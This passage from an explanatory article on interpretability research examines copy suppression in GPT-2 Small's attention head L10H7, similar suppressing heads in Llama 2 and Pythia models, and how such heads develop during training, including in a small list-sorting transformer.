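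Splitting the query into two parts gives a better argument that L10H7 has a single function. If the head sometimes attended to a token for a reason unrelated to predicting it, that attention would not depend on the part of the query along the token's unembedding vector. Keeping only that part would destroy the attention, while keeping only the perpendicular part would preserve it. McDougall and colleagues rarely saw this combination. Attention that depended heavily on one part tended to depend heavily on the other as well.

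But that test used the 5 per cent of positions where the head is most useful, and the 57 failures are also cases with large effects. Neither sample would reveal a second function that makes small changes at many other positions. The score of 45 per cent by absolute change in loss is consistent with such a function, since CSPA reproduces the head's small effects poorly.

Two other functions the head might have, recalling facts and making the model less confident, look like consequences of copy suppression. Campregher and colleagues traced the apparent factual recall to general copy suppression. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7's direct effect spreads probability across the possible next tokens more than any other head's does, and it reduces the model's overconfidence. But any head that lowers the score of a leading prediction will tend to do this, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect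 on confidence may be incidental.

So far, there is good evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main function where its effects are large, and no direct evidence of a distinct second function. The head's small effects remain largely unexplained.

### Copy suppression in other models

L10H7 may be an unusually easy head to explain. The suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found in the Llama 2 models are weaker and sometimes more specialised. Some suppressed predicted words on ordinary text but not the continuation of a repeated random sequence, whereas L10H7 suppresses both. On the name-completion task, the Llama heads did not divide into those that promote the correct name and those that suppress it, so these models probably solve the task differently.

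McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, although weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout and with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Neither dropout nor a shared matrix is therefore necessary for suppressing heads to form. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was a possible explanation because it might lead a model to develop heads that compensate for one another. GPT-2 Small's shared matrix was another, because it makes the model tend to predict the current token again, and suppressing heads might form to counter this. Shared matrices may still make suppression stronger.

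The researchers reported no CSPA score for any head outside GPT-2 Small, and they say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models. If a model spreads suppression over many heads, a high-scoring explanation of one head would account for a smaller share of the whole behaviour.

### How suppressing heads form

To trace how suppression develops after copying in Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head in each trained model that most suppresses the repeated, wrong name on the name-completion task, then followed it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this is L8H9. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model chose the right name only 32 per cent of the time, and less than 1 per cent of the head's attention went to the second mention of the repeated name. That share was 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent by the end of training.

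To test whether the head's training caused the improvement, they copied its final parameters into the model as it was at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The model then chose the right name 69 per cent of the time. The transplant also produced 35 per cent of the improvement in the logit gap between the two names that the model showed by the end of training. That share was 68 per cent for the model with 410 million parameters and 41 per cent for the one with 1 billion.

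Removing the head from the trained model gives different fractions. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing the head's output with its average lowered the logit gap by 2.66, about 59 per cent of the same improvement. In the 410-million-parameter model, the reduction was about 46 per cent of the improvement, less than the transplant achieved. A head's share of a behaviour therefore depends on whether researchers add it to an early model or remove it from a trained one, because the components around it differ.

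The order of development was similar in two GPT-2 models that another group had trained. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would later become the main suppressor had almost no effect, but at the end of training, replacing it clearly weakened the preference for the correct name. This fits the theory that suppression forms to correct earlier copying, but Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also determine the order. On this task, L10H7 suppresses the correct name, whereas the Pythia heads suppress the wrong one.

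In a much smaller model, the training data affected what the attention heads learned. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers were drawn evenly from 0 to 50, each head learned to copy a different part of the range. When the training data favoured lists whose numbers were closer together, the heads first divided the range in the same way, but late in training one head took over copying all the numbers and the other began to suppress every number it attended to.

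How the model used its heads also depended on how much the gaps between numbers varied. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those with the least variation produced models that barely used their second head. More variation led to a suppressing head, and still more led the heads to divide the range. Once suppression had formed, further training on the original, more widely spaced lists did not remove it.

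This suppressing head resembles L10H7 mainly in its OV circuit. It is in the same layer as the copying head, so it cannot detect that head's prediction, which L10H7's mechanism requires. It also increases the model's confidence, whereas L10H7 reduces it. Removing the suppressing head made the model's predictions slightly less certain but left its accuracy unchanged. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts a copying head in whichever direction lowers the loss, reducing confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and increasing it where copying is nearly always right.
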